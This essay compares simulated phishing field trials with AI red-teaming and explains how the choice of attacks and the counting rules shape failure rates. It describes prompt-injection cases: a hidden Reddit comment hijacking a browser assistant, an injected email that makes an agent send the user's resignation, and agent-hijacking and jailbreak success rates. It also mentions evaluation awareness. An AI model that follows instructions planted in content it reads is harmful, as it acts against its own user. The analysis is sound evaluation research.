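# What field trials of simulated phishing reveal about red-teaming as a measure of real vulnerability

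## Simulated phishing, AI red-teaming and the two claims made for them

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker sends a message posing as a bank, a colleague or the IT department to get the recipient to open a link or an attachment, type in a password or send money. Many organisations send fake phishing emails to their own staff to see who falls for them. This practice, called simulated phishing, goes back at least to 2004, when more than 500 cadets at the US Military Academy received such an email, as Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues recount in *Going Spear Phishing* (2014). AI developers do something similar, called red-teaming, when they attack their own models to find and count the failures.

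Simulated phishing and AI red-teaming are both meant to show how often a target would fail against a real attacker and to make it fail less often. Researchers have tested simulated phishing in large field trials, some with control groups, so there is evidence on how well it does both.

### A password notice and a hidden comment

In 2023 UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system, sent some of its employees an email that seemed to come from its IT security team. The email falsely said that the recipient's account had been suspended because of suspicious activity, and offered a link to reset it. Employees who clicked the link failed the test and saw either a page of advice about phishing or a bare error page, depending on the group they had been randomly assigned to at the start of the study. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues,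 describes this email and nine others that the hospital used over eight months.

The lure of a simulated phishing email is its story and wording. The click rate is the share of delivered simulated phishing emails whose link or attachment the recipient opened. Embedded training is advice that appears immediately after an employee fails a simulated attack. The control group received the same simulated attacks as everyone else but got an error page instead of training.

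The AI case involves Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which has a built-in AI assistant. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* describes a demonstration in which a user opens a Reddit discussion and presses a button to summarise the page. One comment contains instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text from human readers until they click on it. The assistant reads the whole page, including the hidden text, and follows the instructions as if the user had given them.

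A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, meant to make it act against its user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input to get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection resembles phishing more closely than jailbreaking does, because in both prompt injection and phishing an outsider plants a message where the target will come across it during ordinary work. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* explicitly compares the two.

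Brave, another browser maker, found Comet's flaw from outside the company that develops it. Red-teaming, by contrast, is done with the developer's consent. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws, often in a controlled environment. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from the company's own browser agent. An automated attacker planted an email in a test inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead.

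The judge, which decides whether an attack like that succeeded, can be a person, a simple rule that searches the output for certain words, or another model. The attack success rate is the share of red-team attacks that the judge counts as successes, using a stated counting method.

### Measurement and improvement

The measurement claim is that the test rate estimates the real failure rate. For a company's staff, this means the click rate estimates how often they would click on phishing sent by criminals. For an AI system, it means the attack success rate estimates the deployment failure rate, which is how often the system fails against the attacks it meets in real use.

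Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teaming traditionally produced qualitative findings, such as which attacks work and where a system is weak, but that people increasingly use it to produce numbers. In a typical example, Anthropic tested a browser agent in 2025 on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without the company's new safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. Anthropic also wrote that internal testing cannot reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content turns up in practice. The 23.6 percent rate therefore describes those 123 cases, and it is unclear how far it applies beyond them.

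The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* has since reported a rate of zero across 129 scenarios for browser agents running Anthropic's later model Opus 5. This makes the measurement claim matter more, because readers may be tempted to assume that zero in the test means zero in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns against this inference because red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have little access or few resources. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) addresses the narrower statistical question of how much one can conclude from a single red-team result when failures are rare.

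The improvement claim is that testing and the training that follows it lower the real failure rate. For staff, this rests on the idea that people learn best right after they make a mistake. OpenAI makes the equivalent claim for Atlas, that real-world risk falls over time as its attacker finds new kinds of injection and the company trains the agent to ignore them. The exercise or its training can also increase failures, which is called backfire.

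Software engineers separated these purposes long ago. In *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguish debug testing, which looks for defects so that programmers can remove them, from operational testing, which aims to measure how reliable the program already is. Operational testing must draw its test cases at random from the inputs the program will meet in use. Debug testers tend to ignore this requirement. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, Strigini and Pizza (1998) describe them as looking for cases they think likely to cause a failure. A good debug tester's tests therefore fail often, but their failure rate is very weak evidence of how often the program will crash for ordinary users.

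Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a company tests its staff with a representative sample of the phishing they receive. The click rate could be an excellent estimate of the real one, even if the staff kept clicking as often as before. Now suppose a red team spends a month on one obscure kind of injection, succeeds nine times in ten, and the developer fixes the weakness. The fix makes the system safer, even though the 90% success rate doesn't estimate how often attacks would succeed in deployment.

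The usual evidence for improvement, however, is a fall in the test rate, and treating that as proof relies on part of the measurement claim. Even if the test gets the level of vulnerability wrong, a fall in the test rate has to correspond to a fall in real vulnerability.

### The weighted sum

One formula covers most of what can go wrong here. Sort the attacks a target meets into types. Let $p_i$ be the share of real attacks that belong to type $i$, and $f_i$ the share of attacks of that type on which the target fails. The real failure rate is

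$$R = \sum_i p_i f_i$$

A tester does not know the $p_i$, or does not try to match them, and sends a mix of their own with shares $q_i$. The test rate is then

$$T = \sum_i q_i f_i$$

In an invented example, a company's staff receive two types of phishing email. Crude parcel notices make up 90 percent of the emails, and staff click on 2 percent of them. The other 10 percent are convincing notes about holiday policy that seem to come from the personnel department, and staff click on 30 percent of those. The real click rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048, or 4.8 percent. A tester who sends equal numbers of both types gets 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.16, or 16 percent, which is more than three times the real rate. A tester who sends only parcel notices gets 2 percent, less than half the real rate. Both testers count correctly and test the same staff, so their results are wrong only because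 of the mix of emails they send.

Changes over time are just as easy to manufacture. If holiday notes make up 80 percent of the spring test but only 20 percent of the autumn test, the click rate falls from 24.4 percent to 7.6 percent. A report would show a drop of more than two thirds even if staff had learned nothing. A control group guards against this because trained and untrained staff face the same mix.

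Even when staff do learn, the test can overstate the improvement. Suppose training cuts clicks on the holiday notes from 30 to 20 percent. The rate on the evenly split test falls by five percentage points, from 16 to 11, while the real rate falls by only one, from 4.8 to 3.8, if attackers carry on as before. If they instead send twice as many holiday notes, so that these make up 20 percent of the total, the real rate becomes 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.056, or 5.6 percent. That is higher than before the training, although the staff are better at one type and no worse at the other. OpenAI says it expects its adversaries to keep adapting.

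The same applies to AI agents, except that the types have different names. Chouldechova and colleagues argue more generally that an attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, which has no definite value until someone specifies a distribution over attack goals, the conditions of the attack and what counts as success. The judge only approximates the success criterion.

The formula also assumes that $f_i$ is the same in the test as in reality. Test recognition can make this false. It is the target's belief, right or wrong, that an attack or situation is an exercise, and for AI models researchers also call it evaluation awareness. The assumption can also fail for more ordinary reasons. For example, UC San Diego Health had to set up its mail system to let the fake emails through, so its click rates apply to phishing that has already got past the filter.

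### The field studies

The main evidence from workplaces comes from seven field studies. Four of them randomized who got which training. These are the studies by Caputo and colleagues and by Ho and colleagues, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), and *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025). Rozema and Davis trained people before sending the test email instead of after a failure. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the training material from the effect of reminding people that phishing exists.

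The remaining two studies did not randomise training. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) studied a programme in which everyone who failed had to take a short course. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) used the logs of a university where clicking brought up the training page. Everyone who received training there had therefore just clicked, and the researchers had to correct for this statistically.

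| Study | Organisation | People | Length | Who received training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caputo and colleagues | Medium-sized organisation, Washington, DC | 1,359 | 3 emails, February to September 2011 | Random: four kinds of training page and a control group |
| Lain and colleagues, *Phishing in Organizations* | Large public company | 14,773 | 15 months, 2019 to 2020 | Random, with a control group |
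| Lain and colleagues, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* | Partner company | 4,554 | 3 emails in 6 weeks | Several experimental conditions and a control population |
| Ho and colleagues | UC San Diego Health | 19,789 | 8 monthly campaigns, 2023 | Random: four kinds of training and a control group |
| Rozema and Davis | US financial technology firm | 12,511 | 1 email each, December 2024 to April 2025 | Random: two kinds of training and a control group |
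| Tóth and colleagues | 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company | Over 1,300 | 12 months, 2024 | Not random: everyone who failed |
| Hydari and colleagues | Large research university | 19,341 | 17 campaigns, June 2016 to February 2020 | Not random: everyone who clicked |

### Where staff and models differ

Nothing in the weighted sum is specific to people, so any conclusion that follows from it alone applies to a browser agent as much as to a hospital clerk. Findings that depend on how people learn and forget need evidence from AI systems before anyone applies them there.

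A tester can attack a model thousands of times from the same starting state. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes an adaptive attacker that gets 100 attempts at each test environment. OpenAI's attacker can try an injection in a simulator, read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revise the injection and run it again. A phishing tester can't repeat an attack on an employee this way, because the employee sees a lure for the first time only once. Tóth and colleagues never sent anyone the same email twice, and sent no one more than ten in the year. For a model, then, the precision of $f_i$ on a given attack depends largely on the tester's budget. The extra access also makes OpenAI's test less realistic, because its in-house attacker sees the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders.

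An update to a model reaches every copy. OpenAI trained a new version of its agent against the attacks it had found and rolled it out to all Atlas users, most of whom had presumably never encountered such an attack. Embedded training reaches only the people who fail, so an employee at UC San Diego Health who ignored the month's simulated phishing email got no lesson from it. But a bad update would also reach every copy, and attackers benefit from the uniformity because an injection that works on one copy will probably work on others with the same settings.

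Staff also remember tests and talk to each other about them. Tóth and colleagues split their participants into 30 random groups partly to stop them warning one another about a test in progress. Kumaraguru et al. (2008), in *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti Phishing Training*, observed that training could help people in the organisation who had never received it directly. This benefits the organisation, but if the control group learns from trained colleagues, the trial underestimates the training's effect. Even if the link leads to a blank page, an employee who fails a phishing test is a slightly different target for the next one. By contrast, a model with fixed weights retains nothing from one attack to the next unless its developer has given it a memory that lasts between sessions.

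## How the choice of attack sets the failure rate

### Ten lures at one hospital

UC San Diego Health took all ten of its phishing emails from the library of Proofpoint, a security vendor. Ho and colleagues report each email's pretext, number of recipients and click rate.

| Lure | What the email said | Recipients | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | IT security has suspended your account; click to reset it | 4,931 | 1.82% |
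| Login account | Hackers have stolen your password; reset it or lose access | 12,720 | 1.85% |
| Open enrolment | The sign-up period for staff benefits is approaching | 14,691 | 7.62% |
| Shared document | Someone has shared a OneDrive document with you | 15,683 | 8.99% |
| Medical document | A doctor has shared a file that needs urgent review | 18,438 | 9.20% |
| DocuSign | A sender with a financial-sounding address has documents for you to review | 23,526 | 9.63% |
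| Building evacuation | HR has a new evacuation plan for you to sign | 17,359 | 10.33% |
| Traffic ticket | You have a speeding fine, which will rise unless you pay | 17,676 | 18.60% |
| Dress code | HR is bringing in a new dress code and will discipline violations | 4,954 | 27.65% |
| Vacation policy | HR has a new policy on vacation and sick time | 17,923 | 30.80% |

Recipients were about 17 times as likely to click on the vacation email as on the Outlook one. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of four tracks, which determined which emails they got and in what order. The Outlook and dress code emails each went to only about a quarter of the staff, but random assignment makes those employees comparable with the rest. Training doesn't explain the spread, because click rates in the control group, which got no training, still ranged from 1.62 to 31.02 percent.

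An email's general topic predicts its click rate poorly. The open enrolment and vacation emails were both made to look like HR messages about benefits, yet one got four times as many clicks as the other.

Suppose a security team tests its staff in spring with the vacation email and the speeding fine, sending each to half of them. At the hospital's rates, 24.7 percent click. In autumn the team uses the two password emails instead, and 1.8 percent click. In a workforce of 1,000, clicks fall from 247 to 18, and the team can report that it has cut its click rate by 93 percent, even though the staff are as susceptible as before. The swap has much the same effect on people with no training, whose click rate falls from 25.7 to 2.5 percent at the control group's rates.

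The average gap between trained and untrained staff at the hospital was 1.7 percentage points. Swapping the lures moves the failure rate by about 23 points, so even a small change in the mix of lures could hide a 1.7-point training effect or create the appearance of one. Ho and colleagues think this may be why some earlier studies, which followed click rates over time without a control group, reported much better results from training than the randomised trials did.

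### Why an email catches one colleague and not another

Between 2012 and 2015, NIST's IT security staff ran 12 phishing exercises on a single unit of about 70 people. The click rate ranged from 1.6 to 49.3 percent, and the staff could not tell whether the exercises were having any effect, so they asked NIST's human factors researchers for help. In three further exercises in 2016, the researchers added a survey asking people why they had or hadn't clicked. *User Context* (Greene, Steves and colleagues, 2018) describes the results.

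A fake voicemail notice caught 8 of 69 people (11.6 percent), an unpaid invoice caught 15 of 73 (20.5 percent) and an order confirmation caught 6 of 66 (9.1 percent). The invoice seemed to come from a fictitious NIST employee called Jill Preston. Some of the people who clicked dealt with payments or contracts and worried that they had missed one. The unit had also recently had trouble over a real unpaid invoice. Many of those who didn't click had nothing to do with invoices, so they wondered why they had received one and looked more closely. Some noticed that the attachment was a zip file although the message mentioned a Word document, and several searched the staff directory for Jill Preston and found nobody.

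People who clicked and people who didn't both saw that the sender had a government email address. The address reassured those who clicked, while some of the others thought it needed checking. Greene and colleagues conclude that people interpret the clues in an email in light of their own work, so the same clue can make the email seem genuine or suspicious.

This also helps explain the earlier results. The email with the 49.3 percent click rate imitated a real attack that had just hit the organisation. Another, at 43.8 percent, accused recipients of breaking a real internet policy at the institute. The message with the 1.6 percent rate was about Ebola and had landed in people's spam folders, so its rate probably measures the effect of the spam filter.

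The evidence is thin in places. Only 29 people clicked in the three surveyed exercises, and the 22 who answered the survey explained their clicks after learning that they had failed a test. Greene and colleagues also give no click rates by job, which would have tested their explanation more directly. The explanation is still plausible, and it matters for the weighted sum because a lure's $f_i$ is an average over the people who receive it. That average can change when the email goes to another department, or to the same department in a month when an invoice has gone missing.

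### Rating the difficulty of a lure

If lures differ this much, a click rate means little unless the tester also reports how hard the lure was to detect. In 2020, three of the four researchers who wrote *User Context* published a method for rating that difficulty, the NIST Phish Scale.

The rater starts by counting the cues, meaning the visible flaws that could give the email away, such as spelling mistakes, suspicious links and odd formatting. The total puts the email in one of three groups: few, some or many. The rater then judges how well the story fits the recipients' work, which NIST calls premise alignment, and marks it as weak, medium or strong. A grid combines the two judgements. Rozema and Davis give it in this form:

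| | Weak fit | Medium fit | Strong fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many cues | Easy | Medium | Medium |
| Some cues | Easy to medium | Medium | Hard |
| Few cues | Medium | Hard | Hard |

Suppose a rater finds some cues that the Jill Preston email is phishing. The email is hard to detect for an employee who pays vendors, because it fits their work closely, but easy to medium for a colleague who never sees an invoice, because the fit is weak. In practice, raters usually give an email one score for the whole organisation.

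Rozema and Davis tested the scale at their financial technology firm. Two members of the IT security team independently rated each of 19 emails, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. Each employee then received one email at random. The click rate was 7.0 percent for emails rated easy to spot, 8.7 percent for medium and 15.0 percent for hard, a difference far too large to be chance in a sample of 12,511.

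It is less clear that the scale accounts for the result, because the labels don't follow its grid. Rozema and Davis's list of emails includes a fake Gmail bounce notice labelled easy, a notice about a restricted mobile device labelled medium and an invitation to a performance review labelled hard. All three have 16 cues and the highest score for fit. A vague warning about software vulnerabilities has 18 cues, more than any other email on the list, and the lowest score for fit. Under the grid it would be easy, but it is labelled hard. The experiment shows that experienced security staff can tell, to some extent, which emails will get more clicks, but it is weaker evidence that they do so by counting cues and judging fit.

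Difficulty also explained less than 1 percent of the variation in who clicked, but most people ignore even a hard lure, so no label on the email could do much to predict which individuals will fall for it. The bigger concern for a tester is that hard lures got only about twice as many clicks as easy ones, while single lures at UC San Diego Health differed by a factor of 17. The two organisations are different, but the comparison suggests that most of the variation between lures is within the difficulty categories.

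### Thirty-six organisations

*Different Seas, Different Phishes* (Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues, 2025) analyses 68,742 simulated phishing emails that one vendor sent to the staff of 36 organisations, mostly in German-speaking countries, over 45 months. Two of the researchers work for the vendor. Two raters applied the Phish Scale to every campaign, and whether the scale predicted clicks depends on how one takes the average.

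| Difficulty | Click rate over all emails | Average of the campaigns' click rates |
|---|---|---|
| Least difficult | 8% | 6.5% |
| Moderately to least difficult | 9% | 6.9% |
| Moderately difficult | 7% | 11.8% |
| Very difficult | 11% | 14.8% |

Click rates rise with difficulty, as expected, when every campaign counts equally, but moderately difficult lures have the lowest rate when every email counts equally, because a few big customers account for much of the total. One organisation received 58 percent of the moderately difficult emails, in six campaigns, and its staff clicked much less in the later ones. A single campaign supplied 70 percent of the very difficult emails. A click rate for "moderately difficult" lures can therefore largely reflect the behaviour of one company's staff, even when it is based on tens of thousands of emails.

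The email's story made more difference than its difficulty rating. Only 3.3 percent of recipients clicked on emails claiming that someone had broken into their account, while 12.5 percent clicked on emails about a limited offer or event. In Braun and colleagues' regression with all the factors, some of the stories, the economic sector and whether the email was tailored to the organisation each had more influence than difficulty. Staff in knowledge-based services clicked 13 percent of the time and staff in manufacturing 7 percent.

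The low rate for the account warnings matches the result at UC San Diego Health, where the two password emails were the least successful, despite the different country and line of work. Braun and colleagues suspect that an alarming email puts people on their guard. Most of their account warnings led to a fake login page, and campaigns with such pages generally had lower click rates, but the page itself can't have deterred recipients because they see it only after they click. The explanation must lie in the emails or in the organisations that received them. Braun and colleagues cannot fully separate these, because each customer helped to choose its own emails rather than being assigned them at random. They advise companies to be careful with account warnings, since the low click rates could lead to false conclusions.

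The Phish Scale counts urgent or threatening language as a cue but gives it no more weight than a spelling mistake. It also leaves much to the rater's judgment. Braun and colleagues found it unclear, for example, whether to count distracting details sentence by sentence or in smaller pieces, and their two raters agreed substantially but not always.

The cue count may soon matter less. Rozema and Davis point out that attackers can now use AI to write phishing emails without the usual mistakes. Such emails would all fall into the bottom row of the grid, where the difficulty is medium or hard and depends only on how well the email fits the recipient's work.

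The scale is therefore useful as a label, since a 2 percent click rate on easy lures is a different result from 2 percent on hard ones. But it is much too coarse to convert a click rate on easy lures into one on hard lures. It also doesn't make click rates comparable between companies, because even when they all send the same email, how well it fits people's work varies.

### Attack success rates and threat models

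Chouldechova and colleagues include the choice of attack in their definition of what a tester of an AI system measures. An attack success rate estimates a probability that depends on the attackers' goals, the conditions of the attack and what counts as success. They call a full specification of these a threat model.

They set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the probabilities behind the rates. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its own probability. They illustrate conceptual coherence with a medical example. If doctors compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, the new drug might look better simply because its patients had less time to die. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise without making the comparison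 fairer.

Researchers make this kind of mistake with jailbreaks. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced a method that varies the settings a model uses to generate text. On a version of Meta's Llama 2, they reported a success rate of 89 percent, against 31 percent for an established method, and concluded that theirs was more effective. But their method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and selected the most promising one, while the established method got a single response. If each try has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98 percent. The gap between 89 and 31 could therefore come entirely from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these figures can't show which method is better, and that a fairer test would have given both methods 392 tries.

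The choice of requests can distort a rate just as badly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that another group had written to test jailbreaks, each meant to break the big AI companies' usage policies. Some asked for tips on using adult dating apps or how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. Even without a jailbreak, the models in that study "failed" on between 31 and 52 percent of the 160 requests. A red team that includes such requests adds items to its attack set that a well-behaved model has no reason to refuse. Errors by the judge can also inflate the rate.

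None of this applies to red-teaming that aims only to show that a failure is possible. One success is enough for that, however the red team chose the attack.

### One model at 11 and 81 percent

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an unusually clear demonstration of how much the choice of attack matters. Its *Technical Blog* describes tests of agent hijacking, or prompt injection against AI agents. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models at the time.

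CAISI used AgentDojo, a testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the harmful task in the hidden instructions.

The best of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and tested them on other workspace tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the red team had not designed them for those settings.

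Because the team tested its attacks on tasks it had held back during development, the 81 percent shows a weakness in the model that the older attacks had missed. If the team had scored the attacks on the same tasks it used to develop them, the figure could have come from quirks of those tasks.

Both figures are correct for their own threat model. The 11 percent is the failure rate against an attacker who uses the best attack already in the framework, and the 81 percent is the rate against a skilled team that has studied this particular model. The failure rate in deployment is a separate quantity that depends on how many real attackers resemble each kind. Still, a developer who had seen only the 11 percent would have badly underestimated what a determined attacker could do.

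Even one set of attacks can produce several different success rates. CAISI picked out five attack tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to downloading and running a malicious script. On average the attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times and counted it as successful if it worked at least once, the average rose to 80 percent. Success rates also differed widely between the five tasks. An average gives the harmless email the same weight as the malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer, so CAISI recommends also looking at each task separately.

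Attackers can still hijack agents that run on models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though far more often against some than others.

Afterwards the organisers tried the successful attacks on the other models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. If a standard set of attacks comes mostly from successes against weak models, a robust model will do very well on it, and we will learn little from its score about the attacks that could still beat it.

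### Keeping the attacks the same

A tester could accept all this and reply that the trend in the failure rate matters, not its level. If the same attacks go out every year, the mix can't change, so a falling rate must mean that the target has improved.

The weighted sum shows how far this is right. Write $\Delta f_i$ for the change in the target's failure rate on attacks of type $i$. With a fixed mix, the test rate changes by

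$$\Delta T = \sum_i q_i \, \Delta f_i$$

and if real attackers also keep their mix, the real failure rate changes by

$$\Delta R = \sum_i p_i \, \Delta f_i$$

If the target has improved on some types of attack and got worse on none, and the test includes every type that real attackers use, neither the test failure rate nor the real one can rise, whatever the weights. The tester can then be confident of the direction of the change but not its size. If the target has improved on some types and got worse on others, the test rate can fall while the real one rises. Publishing the results for each type lets readers check which case applies.

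That reasoning assumes the improvement on the test attacks extends to other attacks of the same type. This is doubtful with staff, because people remember the attacks they have seen. NIST's security team sent its unit the same fake parcel notice three times, and the click rate fell from 28.6 to 12.2 to 7.7 percent. Greene and colleagues had no control group. The staff may have become warier of phishing in general or just learned to recognise that parcel notice. The unpaid invoice, sent after all three parcel notices, still caught 20.5 percent of the unit.

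UC San Diego Health's design offers a way to avoid this problem. Because its four tracks received the emails in different orders, many of the lures reached one random group of staff early in the year and another group later. A company that wants to follow its click rate over time can do the same, so that everyone in each comparison sees the email for the first time.

A model with fixed weights doesn't remember the test, but its developer can train the next version on attacks from a public test set or similar ones. In CAISI's tests, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the older attacks much better than the previous version did. The comparison was fair and the improvement was real, but attacks written a little later still succeeded against the new version 81 percent of the time. To find out whether the upgrade helped against those attacks, a tester would have to run them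 on the previous version too.

A fixed set is therefore good evidence about changes in a target's resistance to those attacks, if the scoring and the number of tries stay the same. It becomes less informative as attackers move on to other methods, and once the failure rate reaches zero, it can't show further improvement. The tester then needs new attacks. Running the old and new sets at least once on the same version of the target keeps the tester from mistaking the effect of the new attacks for a change in the target. Statisticians do much the same when they replace the basket of goods in a consumer price index.

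### What a target for the click rate rewards

Many organisations set a target for their click rate. Rozema and Davis give 2 percent as an example and warn that a company can reach it by sending easily spotted lures that look nothing like a sophisticated attack.

In the hospital's table, two of the ten emails have click rates below 2 percent, and both are about passwords. A security manager could easily meet the target by sending only those, without training anyone, even though almost a third of the staff would still click on a message about vacation policy. A manager who sent the vacation email would learn much more about where the organisation is vulnerable but would miss the target by 29 points.

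The choice of lures can lower the failure rate without anyone cheating. At Rozema and Davis's firm, managers ruled out emails about family emergencies and other distressing subjects, which was considerate but also removed some stories that a criminal would readily use. Braun and colleagues' vendor agreed the content of its emails with its paying customers. When several harmless-looking lures are available and everyone involved wants a low failure rate, such small decisions are likely to favor the lures that fewer people fall for.

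Vendors can have the opposite interest at first, because they look best when the first test goes badly and later ones go well. Switching from lures that are hard to spot to easier ones produces that pattern, though the field studies contain no evidence that vendors do this on purpose. Braun and colleagues compare their overall click rate of 9 percent with rates of 31 and 33 percent from two companies that sell phishing simulations, and suggest that marketing may partly explain the difference.

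AI developers may also be tempted to choose attacks that give a low success rate, such as well-known ones that their model's training already covers. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the choice between old and new attacks changed the rate by 70 percentage points. Researchers promoting a new jailbreak have the reverse incentive, and can raise the rate by using requests that models rarely refuse or by making hundreds of tries. In either case, it helps if somebody with no stake in the result chooses the attacks beforehand and publishes a separate rate for each one. In phishing tests, separate rates would let a board that asks for a 2 percent failure rate see whether password warnings were used to reach it.

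## What is counted as a failure

Someone who receives a simulated phishing email can open it, click the link, enter a password on the page that follows, and report the email to the security team. The failure rate depends on which of these steps the tester counts. The table compares the public company in *Phishing in Organizations*, by Lain and colleagues, with the university that Hydari and colleagues studied and the financial technology firm that Rozema and Davis studied.

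| Step | Company | University | Financial firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the email | Not recorded | 35.15%, where tracked | Not given |
| Clicked | 5.67% | 12.47% | 10.4% |
| Entered a password or did something equally dangerous | 4.14% | 2.99%, where applicable | Not measured |
| Reported the email | 9.4% | 5.62% | 9.6% |

The university's click rate was more than twice the company's, but the company did worse on the more dangerous step, so the ranking of the two organisations depends on which step is counted. Neither ranking is good evidence about whose staff are more careful, because the lures were different and two thirds of the company's participants saw a warning on top of the email.

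The records of each step also have gaps. At the company, a dangerous action meant submitting login details to a fake website or enabling macros, which are small programs inside a document. The company did not check whether the passwords were genuine, so employees who typed nonsense also count as failures. It also could not tell when someone opened an attachment without enabling macros, so Lain and colleagues set the number of clicks equal to the number of dangerous actions for the three emails with attachments. Overall, 73 percent of recorded clicks led to a dangerous action, but because this method counts every click on those three emails as leading to one, the share must have been lower for the five emails with links. At the university, the password figure covers only some of the campaigns, so dividing it by the click rate would not give the share of clickers who entered a password.

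Which step matters most depends on the attack. In a drive-by download, loading the malicious page is enough to infect the computer. In credential phishing, the victim still has to type a password. Ho and colleagues describe their lures as attacks of these two kinds and count every click as a failure. This is cautious, but for password lures it also counts as failures people who saw the fake login page, became suspicious and left.

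Most people neither click nor report. At the university, at least 82 percent of the emails got neither response. The failure rate is about 12 percent if silence counts as a pass, but 94 percent if the university expects everyone to report. At Lain and colleagues' company, 6 percent of those who took the dangerous step and saw no training page reported the email immediately afterwards. A prompt report gives the security team a chance to reset the password before an attacker uses it, but the click rate is the same whether or not the employee reports.

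### False clicks and missing reports

Many email systems open links in incoming messages to check for malicious sites. The phishing platform may record this page load as a click, even though no employee has opened the email.

To avoid counting a scanner's clicks as employees' clicks, UC San Diego Health configured its Microsoft mail system not to scan the simulated emails. But in two of the early months it got one setting wrong for some of the emails, so Microsoft's scanner could follow their links. Ho and colleagues deleted every click that came from a Microsoft internet address. If the scanner and the employee had both opened the link, the employee's click stayed in the data.

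People can also be wrongly counted as resisting an email they never saw. In each of months 3 and 4, the mail system quarantined nearly all the emails meant for one part of the control group. Ho and colleagues excluded those people for that month, because counting them as untrained staff who had resisted the lure would have made training look less effective. The researchers also removed anyone who had not logged in to their Office 365 account during the study, since those people could not have seen the emails.

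Rozema and Davis could not rule out that security software and browser extensions caused some of the recorded clicks. They argue that their large sample reduces the problem, but a large sample only reduces random error. If scanners open 5 percent of all links, the measured click rate will be too high whatever the sample size. Random assignment does help when comparing groups, because scanners should affect each group about equally.

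An employee who phones the help desk instead of pressing the "Report Phish" button has done what the organisation wants, but the platform records no report. Employees' own accounts of what they did are not a reliable substitute for the platform's records. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, people reporting an email could tick a box to say that they had opened the link or attachment. In 13 percent of the reports on simulated emails, people ticked the box when they had opened neither.

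### The first report and the first click

An organisation can survive a click if someone else reports the email in time. Suppose 100 employees receive the same phishing email and ten of them would eventually click. If a colleague reports it after five minutes and the security team soon deletes the remaining copies, perhaps two will have clicked. If the report arrives before anyone clicks, there may be no harm. If nobody reports it, all ten will click, and the attacker may need only one of them. A test that leaves the email in every inbox would give a click rate of 10 percent in all three cases.

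Lain and colleagues tested whether employees could serve as this kind of alarm, an approach they call crowd-sourced phishing detection. The company added a reporting button to the email program of about 21,000 people. Around 10 percent of the reports on simulated emails arrived within 5 minutes of delivery and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. Reporting did not decline over the 15 months.

The researchers estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and at least one report would very probably arrive within five minutes. The second estimate seems optimistic if only 8 employees report. If each report has a 10 percent chance of arriving that quickly, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is 93 percent with 25 reports but only 57 percent with 8.

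The extra work was manageable. Employees reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the exercise, about half of them harmless, but an automatic filter handled most of these and left the IT department about 1.5 a day. In the last five months, employees made 918 reports of real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar messages and linked these reports to 252 campaigns totalling 28,830 emails. They did not measure how many clicks a faster response to the reports would have prevented.

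Rozema and Davis define the Organizational Inoculation Index as the time of the first click minus the time of the first report. A positive value means that the report came first, which they call inoculation.

Only 17 of the email templates received both clicks and reports. The report came first for 9 of these (52.9 percent), and the median index was +0.4 hours. The report came first for 66.7 percent of templates in the control group, 75 percent in the group that watched lectures, and 28.6 percent in the group that had both lectures and interactive exercises. These differences were not statistically significant, though at face value they suggest that the exercises made the organisation slower to report phishing. The figures also do not match the paper's abstract, which gives a range of 36 to 55 percent across the groups.

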